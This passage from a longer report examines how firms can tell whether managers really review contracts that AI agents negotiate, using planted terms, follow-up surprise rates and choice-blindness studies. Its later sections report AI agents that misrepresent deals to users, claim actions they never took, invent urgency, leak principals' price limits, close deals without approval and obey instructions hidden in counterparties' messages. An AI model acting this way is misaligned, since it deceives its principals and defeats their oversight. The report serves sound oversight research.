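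One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and they may also become less willing to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes a general pattern in which both correct detections and false alarms fall as targets become rarer. If contract review works the same way, a manager whose agent seldom brings her a bad draft will refuse fewer good drafts and miss more bad ones. Finding a letter on a screen is very different from reading a contract, so this is an extrapolation, but Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to take it seriously.

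The share of drafts that are altered therefore affects the result. If 10% of the firm's drafts are already objectionable, altering 5% of all drafts raises the total to nearly 15%, a modest change. If only 1% are objectionable, the same test raises the total to about 6%, six times what the manager normally sees, so the test exaggerates her usual vigilance more when her agent writes fewer objectionable drafts.

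Testing an approver takes a long time if altered contracts are kept rare. A manager who approves 100 contracts a year, 5% of them altered, would take ten years to see 50 altered ones. Ten such managers would together see 50 in a year, but the result would describe the group, not any one manager. For a manager who sees few contracts, the firm may have to accept an imprecise estimate of how often she catches changes, or test her on extra practice drafts, which she will probably read more carefully than real ones.

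Airports have used planted threats for years. Threat image projection superimposes an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb on the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that the threat wasn't real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require it and that it helps identify officers who miss too many threats. In the United States, according to Becker and colleagues, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training.

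The airport system also shows that someone has to make sure the test results are complete. GAO, the US government's audit agency, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) make sure individual airports sent complete results to its national database, by hand if automatic uploading wasn't available. The TSA issued new procedures in October 2016. A firm that collects only some of its test results has a similar problem, especially if the missing results come from the managers who score badly. Outsiders can't check how well American screeners do, because the government classifies the scores.

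Planting altered terms may also improve the review. Becker and colleagues tested this by asking students to find a letter T or O among similar shapes, with each target in 10% of the displays. In one experiment they added 50 extra displays that all contained a target, 80% of them the same letter. Detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the extra displays.

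If the same is true of contracts, planting renewal clauses will make the manager better at spotting renewal clauses but not at spotting changes in who pays for damaged stock. That is useful if renewals are the main danger. But her score will rise on the terms the firm tests, and nobody will know whether she has improved on the rest.

Researchers have found few other remedies for the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. Making people wait before they answered didn't remove the effect, which is another reason to doubt that locking the approve button will make a manager read. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity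 over having two people read each scan. A firm that mainly wants to stop more bad contracts might therefore get as much from a second reader as from planting altered terms.

### What reviewers hear about the error rate

An approver may also judge how often drafts are bad from what people tell her. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It received one-page briefs, each with nine financial figures from company filings, and in some briefs Lijo had made one figure wrong. The reviewer could check any figure against the original filing before passing the brief on. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours.

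In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it made at least some checks on all 40 briefs, and no errors got through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing on 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Another version added an instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

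The reviewer's decision was reasonable given the information it had. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the checks would lose an average of 0.03 × 600 = 18 minutes, but at the true rate of 30% the average loss was 180 minutes. Across the three versions, the reviewer corrected all 20 wrong figures for which it had looked up a line that exposed the error, and missed 16 for which it hadn't.

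The experiment tested one AI model on one kind of task, with costs that Lijo had written into the prompt, so it doesn't show that people would behave the same way. People are unlikely to do the arithmetic so exactly. But a manager whose software vendor tells her that 97% of its drafts are sound has a similar reason to stop reading, even if she is careful. A firm should plant altered terms both before and after such an announcement. If the catch rate falls, the vendor's claim has changed how people review, whether or not it was true.

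### Plants that mislead the tester

The easiest way to get a high catch rate is to plant obvious alterations. Anyone who checks the price will notice $4 a box instead of 38 cents. Subtler alterations also vary widely in difficulty. Lijo's reviewers caught 89% of the errors made by putting another company's figure in the brief, which left the same number in two places, but between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. The planted coding defects in *Looks Fine to Me* varied even more in difficulty from task to task.

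A single catch rate therefore depends heavily on the tester's choices as well as on the approver. Someone with no stake in the result should pick the terms, preferably by copying bad clauses from the firm's past contracts. The tester can also plant several sizes of the same fault, such as prices of 41, 45 and 60 cents against the limit of 40, and report the catch rate for each.

Approvers can also learn to recognise signs that a term was planted, without getting better at noticing bad terms. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, because the image is flawed or the threat is in an implausible place. A screener could spot those without getting better at finding real bombs. In contracts, the giveaway might be a clause written in a slightly different style, a missing comment from the supplier, or a file with a new modification date.

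To check whether the planted terms are recognisable as plants, the tester can pair each altered draft with one that contains a natural fault of the same kind, and ask people outside the test which of the two is the plant. With 50 pairs, random guessing gives about 25 correct answers and reaches 32 or more only about 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the plants are recognisable.

The negotiating agent can also spoil the test unintentionally. If it can read the altered draft, it may warn the manager that the contract no longer matches what it agreed to. If she then stops the draft, the log will show that she caught the change. But the agent would not warn her about a renewal clause it had accepted itself, which is the kind of clause she most needs to notice. The tester should alter the draft after the agent has finished, keep the altered file where the agent can't read it,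 and record any warning the manager receives.

A warning from separate checking software is different if that software would also flag natural faults. The firm can then report the catch rate with and without the software, though only the rate without it measures the human's own checking.

Planted terms may be a poor substitute for natural faults, even when they are realistic and nobody recognises them as plants. Lijo notes that planted defects can overstate detection, and had intended to compare them with natural errors, but the AI model that drafted the briefs made none in 140 attempts. For contracts, part of the gap arises because planted terms and real ones differ in their mix of types. Suppose half of the manager's 50 plants were prices over the limit and half were renewal clauses, and she caught 24 of the 25 prices and 6 of the 25 renewals, or 60% overall. If four in five of the objectionable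 terms in her real contracts are renewals, her expected catch rate is 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 96%, or about 38%.

Reweighting covers only the kinds of term that somebody thought to plant, so the firm should compare the result with what independent readers find in ordinary drafts. In the example from the comprehension test, the readers found 20 objectionable drafts, of which the approver had stopped 7, or 35%, with an interval of about 18% to 57%. That fits the reweighted 38% much better than the raw 60%. If the figure for ordinary drafts were well below 38%, the tester could check the readers' notes for the faults she missed and plant those next.

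## Tracking terms that surprise people after approval

Planted terms reveal only the faults that a tester thought of planting. Other faults stay in the contracts until somebody at the firm runs into them. Suppose a lorry brings the box firm 50,000 boxes that nobody there remembers ordering, and the purchasing manager traces them to the renewal clause in last year's contract. This is a surprise, meaning a term that the principal discovered after approval, did not expect, and would have contested.

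### Which agreements to count

The surprise rate is the share of approved agreements in which the principal later finds a term they didn't expect and would have contested. The denominator should include only agreements that somebody has followed up, because the others may contain surprises that nobody has reported. Suppose the firm approved 200 contracts, and the manager has complained about unexpected terms in 6 of them. Dividing complaints by approvals gives 3%, which mostly reflects how often she complains. A colleague then asks her about 50 contracts chosen at random, and 9 of them contain a term that she didn't expect and would have contested. The estimated surprise rate is therefore 18%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 31%.

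The person who is surprised by a term is often not the person who approved it. An accounts clerk may be astonished by an invoice for a second year of boxes, but if the manager knew about the renewal and wanted it, the firm was not surprised. Whoever follows up a report should check with the approver and anyone else who decides what the firm will accept.

### Surprising terms and surprising outcomes

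People also regret agreements that they understood. Suppose a manager approves a contract that ties the price of boxes to the market price of paper, paper rises by 30%, and the boxes now cost 49 cents instead of 38. If she understood the link, she took a risk that turned out badly. The term surprised her if she thought 38 cents was a fixed price, or if she read the clause but believed it could only lower the price.

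Mortgages show how common it can be for people to misunderstand terms they have approved. Ayres and Schwartz (2014), in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, describe a comparison by Bucks and Pence of what American borrowers believed about their adjustable-rate loans with what lenders reported. Some 40% of the borrowers thought their interest rate could rise by at most one percentage point at each adjustment, but fewer than 2% of the loans had a cap that low. A borrower who expected a one-point cap and then got a two-point rise had misunderstood the loan from the start, whereas one who knew the cap was two points was only unlucky.

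To tell whether the term surprised the manager or only the outcome did, the firm can ask her, "Before paper prices went up, what did you think the contract said about that?" If her answer matches the text, only the outcome surprised her. She may misremember, or remember in her own favour, so a prediction she wrote down at approval, such as an answer to a comprehension question, is much better evidence. If she answered the renewal question correctly in January and the lorry still surprised her fourteen months later, she understood the term and then forgot it. The firm needs better reminders, but she did not rubber-stamp that term.

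### Follow-ups, disputes and second approvals

The best way to collect surprises is a scheduled follow-up that asks what the principal expects before showing them anything. For the box contract it would run like this:

1. Someone who had no part in the deal picks approved contracts at random.
2. They ask the manager, without the text in front of her, "What happens next March if you do nothing?"
3. They show her the clause.
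4. They ask whether she would have refused it or asked for a change, given what the firm got in return.

The last question has to come after the text because, according to Ayres and Schwartz, people who are wrong about a term may not be able to judge its importance until they learn how they are wrong. The wording of the second step also matters. In their example, a website's users might answer "Have you given the website permission to use any photographs that you upload?" quite differently from a question about selling pictures of their friends for funeral home advertisements. A vendor that wanted to find few surprises would ask the vague question, while the funeral question suggests that the contract contains something sinister. Asking what will happen in a plain, likely situation avoids both problems.

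Disputes and requests to renegotiate are easy to collect, and people rarely start them without a real grievance. But they arrive only after a term has taken effect and harmed someone enough to be worth an argument. On April Fools' Day in 2010, the video game retailer Gamestation added a clause to its online terms in which customers surrendered their immortal souls. More than 7,000 people bought something that day, and according to the press report that Ayres and Schwartz cite, nobody noticed. The software company PC Pitstop hid a reward offer in its licence, and four months passed before a user claimed the $1,000. Counting disputes would have revealed no surprises in either case.

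Some disputes don't come from surprise at the terms. A buyer who has found a cheaper supplier has an incentive to say he never knew about the renewal clause, and many requests to renegotiate follow a change in the market. Someone has to read each dispute or request and decide whether the person misunderstood a term or is disappointed with the result.

The third method is to show the manager the whole agreement, with every term explained, and ask whether she would approve it again. This can turn up objections to terms the interviewer would not have thought to ask about. But it also mixes the two kinds of regret, because she now knows how the deal turned out. The interviewer can reduce this problem by asking early, before events make the deal look good or bad, or by showing her the original day's prices and asking whether she would have signed that day. Her answer may still be too favourable,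 because people tend to defend whatever they believe they chose, as the experiments on switched choices below illustrate.

### Terms that haven't operated yet

A clause about faulty goods can't surprise anybody until some goods are faulty, unless somebody asks. The surprise rate therefore depends heavily on when the firm measures it. Suppose the manager approves 100 contracts in January, for delivery in March, and the firm records every surprise that she reports without prompting:

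| Term | Contracts with it | Operated by month 3 | Surprises by month 3 | Operated by month 15 | Surprises by month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery surcharge | 30 | 30 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Automatic renewal | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Cap on compensation for faulty boxes | 50 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If no contract surprises her twice, the rate is 3% after three months and 16% after fifteen, although her January review has not changed. A firm that reported only the first figure would think her a careful reader. Comparing this year's agent with last year's would also be misleading unless the contracts were the same age, because newer contracts have had less time to go wrong.

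Surprise rates are steadier when calculated only over contracts where the term has taken effect. The surcharge surprised her in 10% of those contracts, and renewal in 60%. The compensation cap surprised her in 1 of 2, which is almost useless as an estimate because the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 91%. The other 48 caps haven't yet applied. The scheduled follow-up has a clear advantage here because the colleague can ask about them without waiting for a bad batch of boxes. If the colleague asks about 25 of them and finds that the manager didn't expect and would have contested 10, about 19 of the 48 would probably surprise her if they took effect.

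One surprise can also alert a person to the same term in other contracts. If the first renewal had come months before the others, the manager would have searched her files for the clause and cancelled the other 11 contracts in time. Those contracts would never have surprised her, even though she approved them all without expecting the clause. When a term surprises her, the firm should therefore find and count every contract containing it that she approved before that date.

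Surprises put a limit on the catch rate as well. Every contract that contains one was objectionable when the manager approved it. If she refused or returned some number of drafts, at most all of those were objectionable, so:

catch rate ≤ drafts stopped / (drafts stopped + surprises)

If she stopped 12 drafts that January, her catch rate was at most 12 of 15, or 80%, based on the first three months of evidence. After fifteen months, the limit falls to 12 of 28, or 43%. The auditor can calculate this limit without estimating the base rate. But it depends on classifying surprises correctly, and it will look too high if nobody asks about them.

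### Worse deals that nobody minded

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let its AI model Claude buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. An agent then posted offers and haggled on the office messaging system with a $100 budget. No agent went back to its human for approval, an arrangement that Anthropic does not recommend outside the experiment. In the one market whose trades people carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

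Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time for comparison. In two of the four, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. Anthropic estimates that for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. These estimates may be a little high, since Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities. In the most striking case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 in one market and $38 in another.

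Afterwards Anthropic showed the participants the results of all four markets without saying which was real. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant an even deal and either end of the scale meant one side had been treated unfairly. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

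The ranking is weak evidence that people couldn't tell the difference. With 28 people, a 17 to 11 split is consistent with a coin toss (p = 0.345), but also with a population in which three-quarters prefer the stronger agent. People were also ranking whole bundles of goods, so someone could sensibly prefer the market where the weaker agent had found a nicer lamp. The fairness ratings look stronger, though they depend on what the ends of the scale meant. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller, good deals by Opus buyers and Opus sellers would pull the average in opposite directions and cancel out. Still, Anthropic also asked directly about satisfaction and found only a small difference, which was not statistically significant.

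A low surprise rate doesn't show that an agent represented someone well. Surprise measures the gap between the terms and what the person expected, and $38 is a plausible price for a broken bike. An agent can lose its principal a few dollars on every deal for years without ever surprising them. Similarly, a renewal clause will never surprise a manager who assumes that every supplier will lock her in.

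To find out how well the agent bargains, the firm would have to put a different agent through the same negotiations, as Anthropic did. Asking for approval wouldn't necessarily have helped the bike's owner, who might well have approved $38, but it would probably have helped the participant whose agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### Defending a choice that someone else made

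Participants in Project Deal had not chosen the terms themselves. Interviewing people about choices they did make raises another difficulty, because they may accept a choice they did not make if the interviewer presents it as theirs. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each pair. For 3 of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Counting every later hint of suspicion raised the total to no more than 26%.

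Most of the others explained their "choice" as confidently and in as much detail as they explained real choices, and some pointed to features that only the switched face had. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness.

In *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), 180 supermarket customers in Sweden compared two jams and two teas. When they went to taste or smell their favourite again, the experimenters secretly gave them the other product. Customers detected about a third of the switches, even counting anyone who said the flavour seemed stronger the second time. Half of the customers expected to take their chosen product home, which gave them a reason to be more careful, but they noticed the switch no more often than the others with jam and less often with tea (20% against 46%).

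The experiment closest to a contract is Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, which asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 written moral or political statements. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments ought to be "forbidden" to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to agree that it ought to be "permitted". People read the altered statements aloud and discussed them, and 69% accepted at least one reversal. People with stronger opinions noticed more of the reversals, but they still accepted 31% of those on statements they had rated at the very end of the scale.

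Other studies have found similar results. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the test in Singapore with faces on a computer, and participants noticed 16.9% of switches at the time. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people corrected 61% of the questionnaire answers that researchers had altered. Most of those who made corrections assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers and then justify their choice. They noticed 9% of the 200 times Wu switched the answers.

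The main criticism is that many people notice the switch and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues ran the test on 64 people while measuring their pupils, which widen at unexpected events. Pupils widened after switches whether or not the participant mentioned them. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked people to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet. From this evidence they estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of the switches they didn't report at the time. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had thought the switches were part of the experiment.

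That estimate combines two different results. People later identified 83% of the switches they hadn't reported when the pictures were colour photographs, but only 29% when they were black-and-white faces, as in the original study. Some of that 29% were probably guesses, since people also picked out about 9% of the pairs that nobody had switched. Grassi and colleagues concede that later identification is an indirect measure of what people noticed at the time. They also used no card tricks, so their participants could easily blame the computer. Some choice blindness therefore seems real, but the early figures exaggerate it.

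| Study | What people chose | Reported at the time | Reported by any measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Jam | 14% | 33% |
| Hall and colleagues | Tea | 14% | 32% |
| Hall and colleagues | Agreement with moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Hall and colleagues | Agreement with current issues | 49% | 50% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
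| Grassi and colleagues | Faces | 60% | 72% |

Counting only the surprises people report leaves out both those who miss a mismatch and those who notice it but keep quiet. Wu found nine people who had not objected to a single switch but described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards. Asking directly uncovers many more cases. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants noticed 18.9% of switches at the time, but 60.9% when the researchers also counted later reports.

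The experiments are also a reason to ask the manager what she expected before mentioning what she approved. If the interviewer opens with "You approved this renewal clause; was that what you wanted?", the manager may start producing reasons why it was. The percentages from the experiments won't carry over to a manager who never read a clause, because nobody switched her choice and she has more at stake than a shopper tasting jam. But she is under the same pressure to explain a decision recorded as hers.

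### Surprising terms in law

Some legal rules already let people out of terms they had no reason to expect. Under section 305c of the German Civil Code, a clause in one party's standard terms does not become part of the contract if it is so unusual in the circumstances that the other party need not expect it. The contract's outward appearance counts, so it can matter where the drafter put the clause. The rule covers terms that one side wrote in advance for use in many contracts, not terms the parties negotiated individually, so it may cover very little of a contract in which two AI agents bargained over every clause.

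Section 211 of the US *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* covers standardised agreements. As Ayres and Schwartz paraphrase it, a term is not part of the agreement if the other side had reason to believe that the person would not have signed had they known about it. This is close to the definition of an objectionable agreement, but it also depends on what the drafter had reason to believe. The box manager's own surprise would prove little under either rule. A survey showing that most buyers in her position didn't expect the clause would be much better evidence that the clause was unusual and that the supplier had reason to know it would deter buyers.

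Ayres and Schwartz would make sellers collect that evidence. They argue that trying to get consumers to read contracts is hopeless, and that the law should concentrate on terms that are worse than consumers expect, a gap they call "term optimism". People know a lot about contracts they haven't read, from friends, experience and similar purchases. For example, car buyers know that a warranty runs out, but borrowers are less likely to expect a penalty for paying off a mortgage early.

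Under the proposal, a seller with more than 500 employees or $20 million in annual retail sales would periodically survey its customers about what their contract says. If a term is at least as good as the median customer expects, the seller can enforce it even from the small print. If significantly more than half of customers expect something better, the seller must put the term in a standard warning box and get separate agreement to it. If the seller doesn't, courts would presume the term unenforceable. Rivals and consumer groups could run their own surveys, which should discourage sellers from slanting questions in their own favor.

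A seller's survey must have at least an 80% chance of detecting a five-point departure from 50%, which takes roughly 600 to 800 customers, depending on the statistical test. A firm with one purchasing manager could not run a survey that large, but a company that sells negotiating agents to thousands of firms could. It could then warn approvers about the clauses that earlier approvers had most often misjudged.

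The proposal's majority threshold ignores a term that would horrify 40% of customers, but genuine ratification depends on what the individual principal would contest. Warnings may also not achieve much. In an experiment by Joshua Mitts that Ayres and Schwartz cite, a warning box improved people's understanding by only 9% to 10%, although six such warnings did make people less likely to choose the provider. Ayres and Schwartz also tried out their survey method by asking 242 people in New Haven 25 questions about Facebook's terms. People judged many of the terms correctly and were too optimistic about a few, but the researchers warn that the sample was too small and unusual to show which Facebook terms are surprising.

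### Keeping the surprise rate low

A vendor can keep its reported surprise rate low by not asking people whether they were surprised. If its dashboard counts only complaints, making it harder to complain lowers the rate. Sending a survey that few people answer has a similar effect. Suppose the vendor asks 60 approvers about one contract each, 45 reply, and 9 of those report a surprise. The vendor can report 20%, but the true rate for all 60 could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the people who didn't reply were surprised, to 40%, if all of them were. The vendor should publish that range with the rate. Independent readers can also check some of the approved contracts for objectionable terms that nobody has reported.

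A satisfaction survey a week after approval will find few surprises, because hardly any terms will have taken effect. It may also catch people while they are still persuading themselves that they like the deal. In the Singapore study, participants came to prefer faces they had been led to believe they chose, but the change lasted minutes and had gone when the researchers checked days or weeks later. The firm should set the survey dates before the first contract arrives, with one shortly before any cancellation deadline, when a surprise is still easy to fix.

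A drafter can also keep a term from being counted as a surprise by mentioning it vaguely in the summary. Suppose the summary reads, "This agreement may include provisions on duration, renewal and additional charges." That is accurate, but the manager can't learn from it whether or how the agreement renews. When the lorry turns up, the vendor can point out that it disclosed renewal and refuse to count the complaint. Ayres and Schwartz note that under American advertising law, a literally true advertisement can still be unlawful if it leaves consumers with a false impression. In one case, the government alleged that a company had advertised a "No Hassle Money Back Guarantee" while its terms made customers wait 88 days before they could apply for a refund. The count of surprises should likewise depend on what the manager expected, even if the summary mentioned the term.

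The distortion that is hardest to spot comes from the negotiating agent's own explanations. Suppose a manager asks the agent why the firm has another 50,000 boxes, and it replies that the renewal clause secured the 38-cent price, that the clause was in the draft she approved, and that most firms prefer a reliable supply. She finds this reasonable and drops the matter, so the log shows a question the agent resolved rather than a surprise. The explanation may be true, and if she would gladly have traded renewal for two cents a box, she has no grievance about the term. But she is now judging that trade after hearing the agent's reasons, with the boxes already in the warehouse. Before the agent answers, the firm should record what she expected and whether she would have objected to the clause. Someone else can then check the negotiation record to see whether the supplier ever offered a lower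 price in return for it.

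## How agents, approvers and organisations can distort the indicators

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Tricks that distort one indicator, such as decoy terms or contracts left open on an idle screen, usually don't affect the others, so an auditor can catch them by comparing indicators. That comparison fails when a single cause changes several indicators together. If the agent's summary of a contract is false, the box firm's manager can still spend long enough reading it, answer questions about it correctly and approve with confidence. The three records will be consistent, but only because they all depend on the same false summary.

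### Who gains from a good score

The firm, as principal, needs accurate indicators, but most of the other people involved would rather have flattering ones. The company that sells the negotiating agent wants few refusals and enough signs of human review to reassure its customers' lawyers. The manager who approves deals wants to look careful and get through her queue. The people who run the approval process want to tell a regulator or an insurer that a human approved every deal, and a named approver is useful to them if a deal goes wrong. The supplier doesn't care about the firm's scores, but it profits when a term that is bad for the firm gets past a check everybody trusts.

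The indicators can become misleading without anybody cheating. Suppose the agent's vendor tries two styles of summary, each on 100 draft agreements with a renewal clause that the customer would refuse. Approvers stop 40 drafts when the summary opens with the renewal clause and 10 when it mentions it in the last line. If the vendor keeps whichever style gets fewer refusals, it will bury the clause, even if nobody there meant to hide it. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop, in which developers who train on the reactions of inattentive overseers reinforce the poor oversight.

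### Agents that misreport the deal

A manager who relies on her agent's account of a negotiation needs that account to be true. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' accounts are true using PRESENT, a framework that runs the same negotiation with and without a user. They ran 11,200 negotiations, half under each condition, across seven games and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. The games included selling a bicycle, splitting $100 and dividing camping supplies.

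Two copies of the same model bargained with each other. Some negotiations included a user for one side, played by another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The user knew what each outcome was worth, instructed the agent, answered its questions on a private channel, and had to consent before a deal became final, but could not see the messages between the two agents. The box manager's position is much closer to this user's than to that of someone approving computer commands.

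A further model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then searched the transcripts for three ways of misleading a user. An agent could report something that contradicted the negotiation or left out an important alternative, claim to have done something it hadn't, or invent urgency. Agents did at least one of these in 14.3% of games. They misreported in 13.0%, falsely claimed to have done something in 3.3% and invented urgency in 2.5%.

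The rate depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in 50% of games, GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%, and the other six models in 3.4% to 16.3%. Without Haiku the average would be 9.2%. The two OpenAI models had the lowest rates, but the judge was also an OpenAI model, which could explain some of the gap between companies. To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 20 negotiations by hand. The judge scored 0.84, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms, but 20 negotiations are too few to rule out a bias towards OpenAI models.

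The agents still misled the user in 8.6% of games when the user was passive, answering every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you". In one of these games, the agent told the user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system" for closing the deal.

Agents that misled their users did not earn significantly more, as the correlation between misreporting and payout was only 0.03. Sides with an active user earned 13.7% more on average, but that gain came from what the user told the agent, and it disappeared when the user was passive. A firm that judged its agent by the prices it obtained would therefore not detect the false reports.

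The count includes honest mistakes as well as deception, and one game contained both. The other side offered two hats and kept three books and a ball. The agent told its user that the offer was the two hats and the ball, and the user approved. The agent then identified the error in its private reasoning, but in its next message it attributed the mismatch to the system and asked the user to approve the deal "as I negotiated it". The experimenters' software had attached the real terms to that request, and the user refused.

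No human took part in these experiments. When Pan and colleagues tried two other models as the user in two of the games, the rate stayed between 13.5% and 16.2%, so the result doesn't depend on one simulated user. But a manager on her fiftieth approval of the day may not bother to compare a message with the attached terms, whereas a simulated user doesn't get tired.

### What a false summary does to the record

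Suppose the agent's 480-word summary describes the box contract as a one-time order, although the contract renews every year. The indicators could then look like this:

| Indicator | What the record shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments | She sent the draft back for an earlier delivery date | The new version still renews |
| Review time | 2 min 20 s, enough to read all 480 words | She never opened the contract |
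| Comprehension | Every answer correct | The tester wrote the questions from the summary |
| Planted terms | She stopped nearly all the altered drafts | The tester had altered the summaries to match |
| Surprise | None in the first year | The clause hasn't taken effect yet |

A tester can measure how much an approver depends on the agent's summaries by planting objectionable terms in draft contracts and stating them in only some of the summaries. Suppose she stops 45 of 50 drafts (90%) when the summary states the planted term, and 5 of 50 (10%) when only the contract does. If the agent's summaries disclose the bad term in half of her real objectionable drafts, she catches 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%, or 50%, of them.

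The easiest defence is to have software that the agent doesn't control attach the exact terms to every request for approval, which worked in the game with the hats. For a long contract, the approver also needs the comparison with earlier orders, since a person can't check 6,000 words as easily as two hats and a ball.

Showing users the exact terms doesn't reveal whether an agent has misrepresented their alternatives. In another game, an agent urged its user to accept by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, which the seller had never said. The terms on the consent screen would have been accurate, and only the transcript could have exposed the claim.

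Giving people the transcript may not make agents more truthful. In a further test with four of the models, Pan and colleagues let the user see the agents' messages, and the user was misled in 13.9% of games, compared with 13.4% without the transcript. That comparison measured what agents told their users, not how often users noticed that it was misleading, so a transcript may still help a careful reader. A busy manager would get more from software that shows the supplier's latest message beside the agent's report of it. Independent readers could also compare a random sample of reports with their transcripts to estimate how often the firm's agent misreports.

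Removing the consent step cut the rate to 4.3%, probably because agents no longer had to describe a finished deal. This suggests that much of the false information reaches the user through requests for approval. It is still a poor argument for abolishing approval, since a user who is never asked can't refuse.

### Acceptable terms, unfaithful bargaining

An agent can also fail its principal without leaving any sign in the agreement. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) built SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an agent negotiates refunds, medical bills, deposits and sales for a simulated principal. The principal sets a limit that the agent must never go below and a higher threshold above which it may accept alone, and the agent must ask about any offer in between. The other side follows a script that exploits whatever the agent gives away. Liu ran 17 open-weight models through 1,435 scenarios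 each and checked the logs against duties drawn from agency law.

The models reached 13,755 agreements. In 48% of them, the agent had breached loyalty, authority or confidentiality at least once, with rates ranging from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Models that closed more deals generally represented their principals better too, so a model's deal rate is some evidence of how well it represents them, but it can't be used to certify any particular agreement.

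Most of these breaches would not show in a contract. For 15 of the 17 models, the agent accepted terms worse than the principal's limit in at most 6% of scenarios. Revealing the limit to the other side was far more common, at 2% to 80% depending on the model. If the box firm's agent tells the supplier that the manager will pay up to 40 cents, the manager will receive a draft at 40 cents, understand it, approve it after a proper review, and never be surprised by it. In Liu's tests, a simple rule-based agent that normally captured 70% of the available gain captured none once Liu added a sentence revealing the limit. Real AI counterparties are less harsh than Liu's script and often fail to use such information.

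The 48% is therefore not a base rate of objectionable agreements. The manager's approval of a 40-cent price may be genuine. Someone has to read the negotiation to learn whether her agent gave the price away, because no indicator based on her behaviour can show it.

Some deals also bypass the approver. In 2% to 23% of scenarios, agents either accepted an offer they were meant to ask about first or shared a protected document without permission. Deals made without approval are missing from the refusal rate, the review times and the comprehension scores. Liu tried a software guard that blocks binding steps without a recorded approval. On the one model tested, it stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but it didn't stop disclosures, because it doesn't read messages.

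An approval can also go out of date. In 30% of situations the principal raised the limit partway through the negotiation, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards satisfied only the old limit. An approval should therefore apply to one exact version of the terms and lapse when the principal's instructions change.

The supplier can try to influence the agent by hiding instructions in its messages. Liu put such instructions in some of the other side's messages, telling the agent to reveal identity details or accept the offer, and agents obeyed in 5% to 57% of the scenarios that contained one. A supplier might also tell the agent to leave renewal out of the summary, although Liu didn't test that. If a separate system wrote the summary from the contract alone, instructions in the messages wouldn't reach it, but the contract itself could still contain one. Liu tested models of up to 120 billion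 parameters and none of the leading commercial systems, which may resist better.

### Agents that argue for approval

An agent that summarises an agreement accurately can still argue persuasively for signing it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The AI systems, which the researchers instructed to persuade, shifted people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity, and those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to professional fundraisers.

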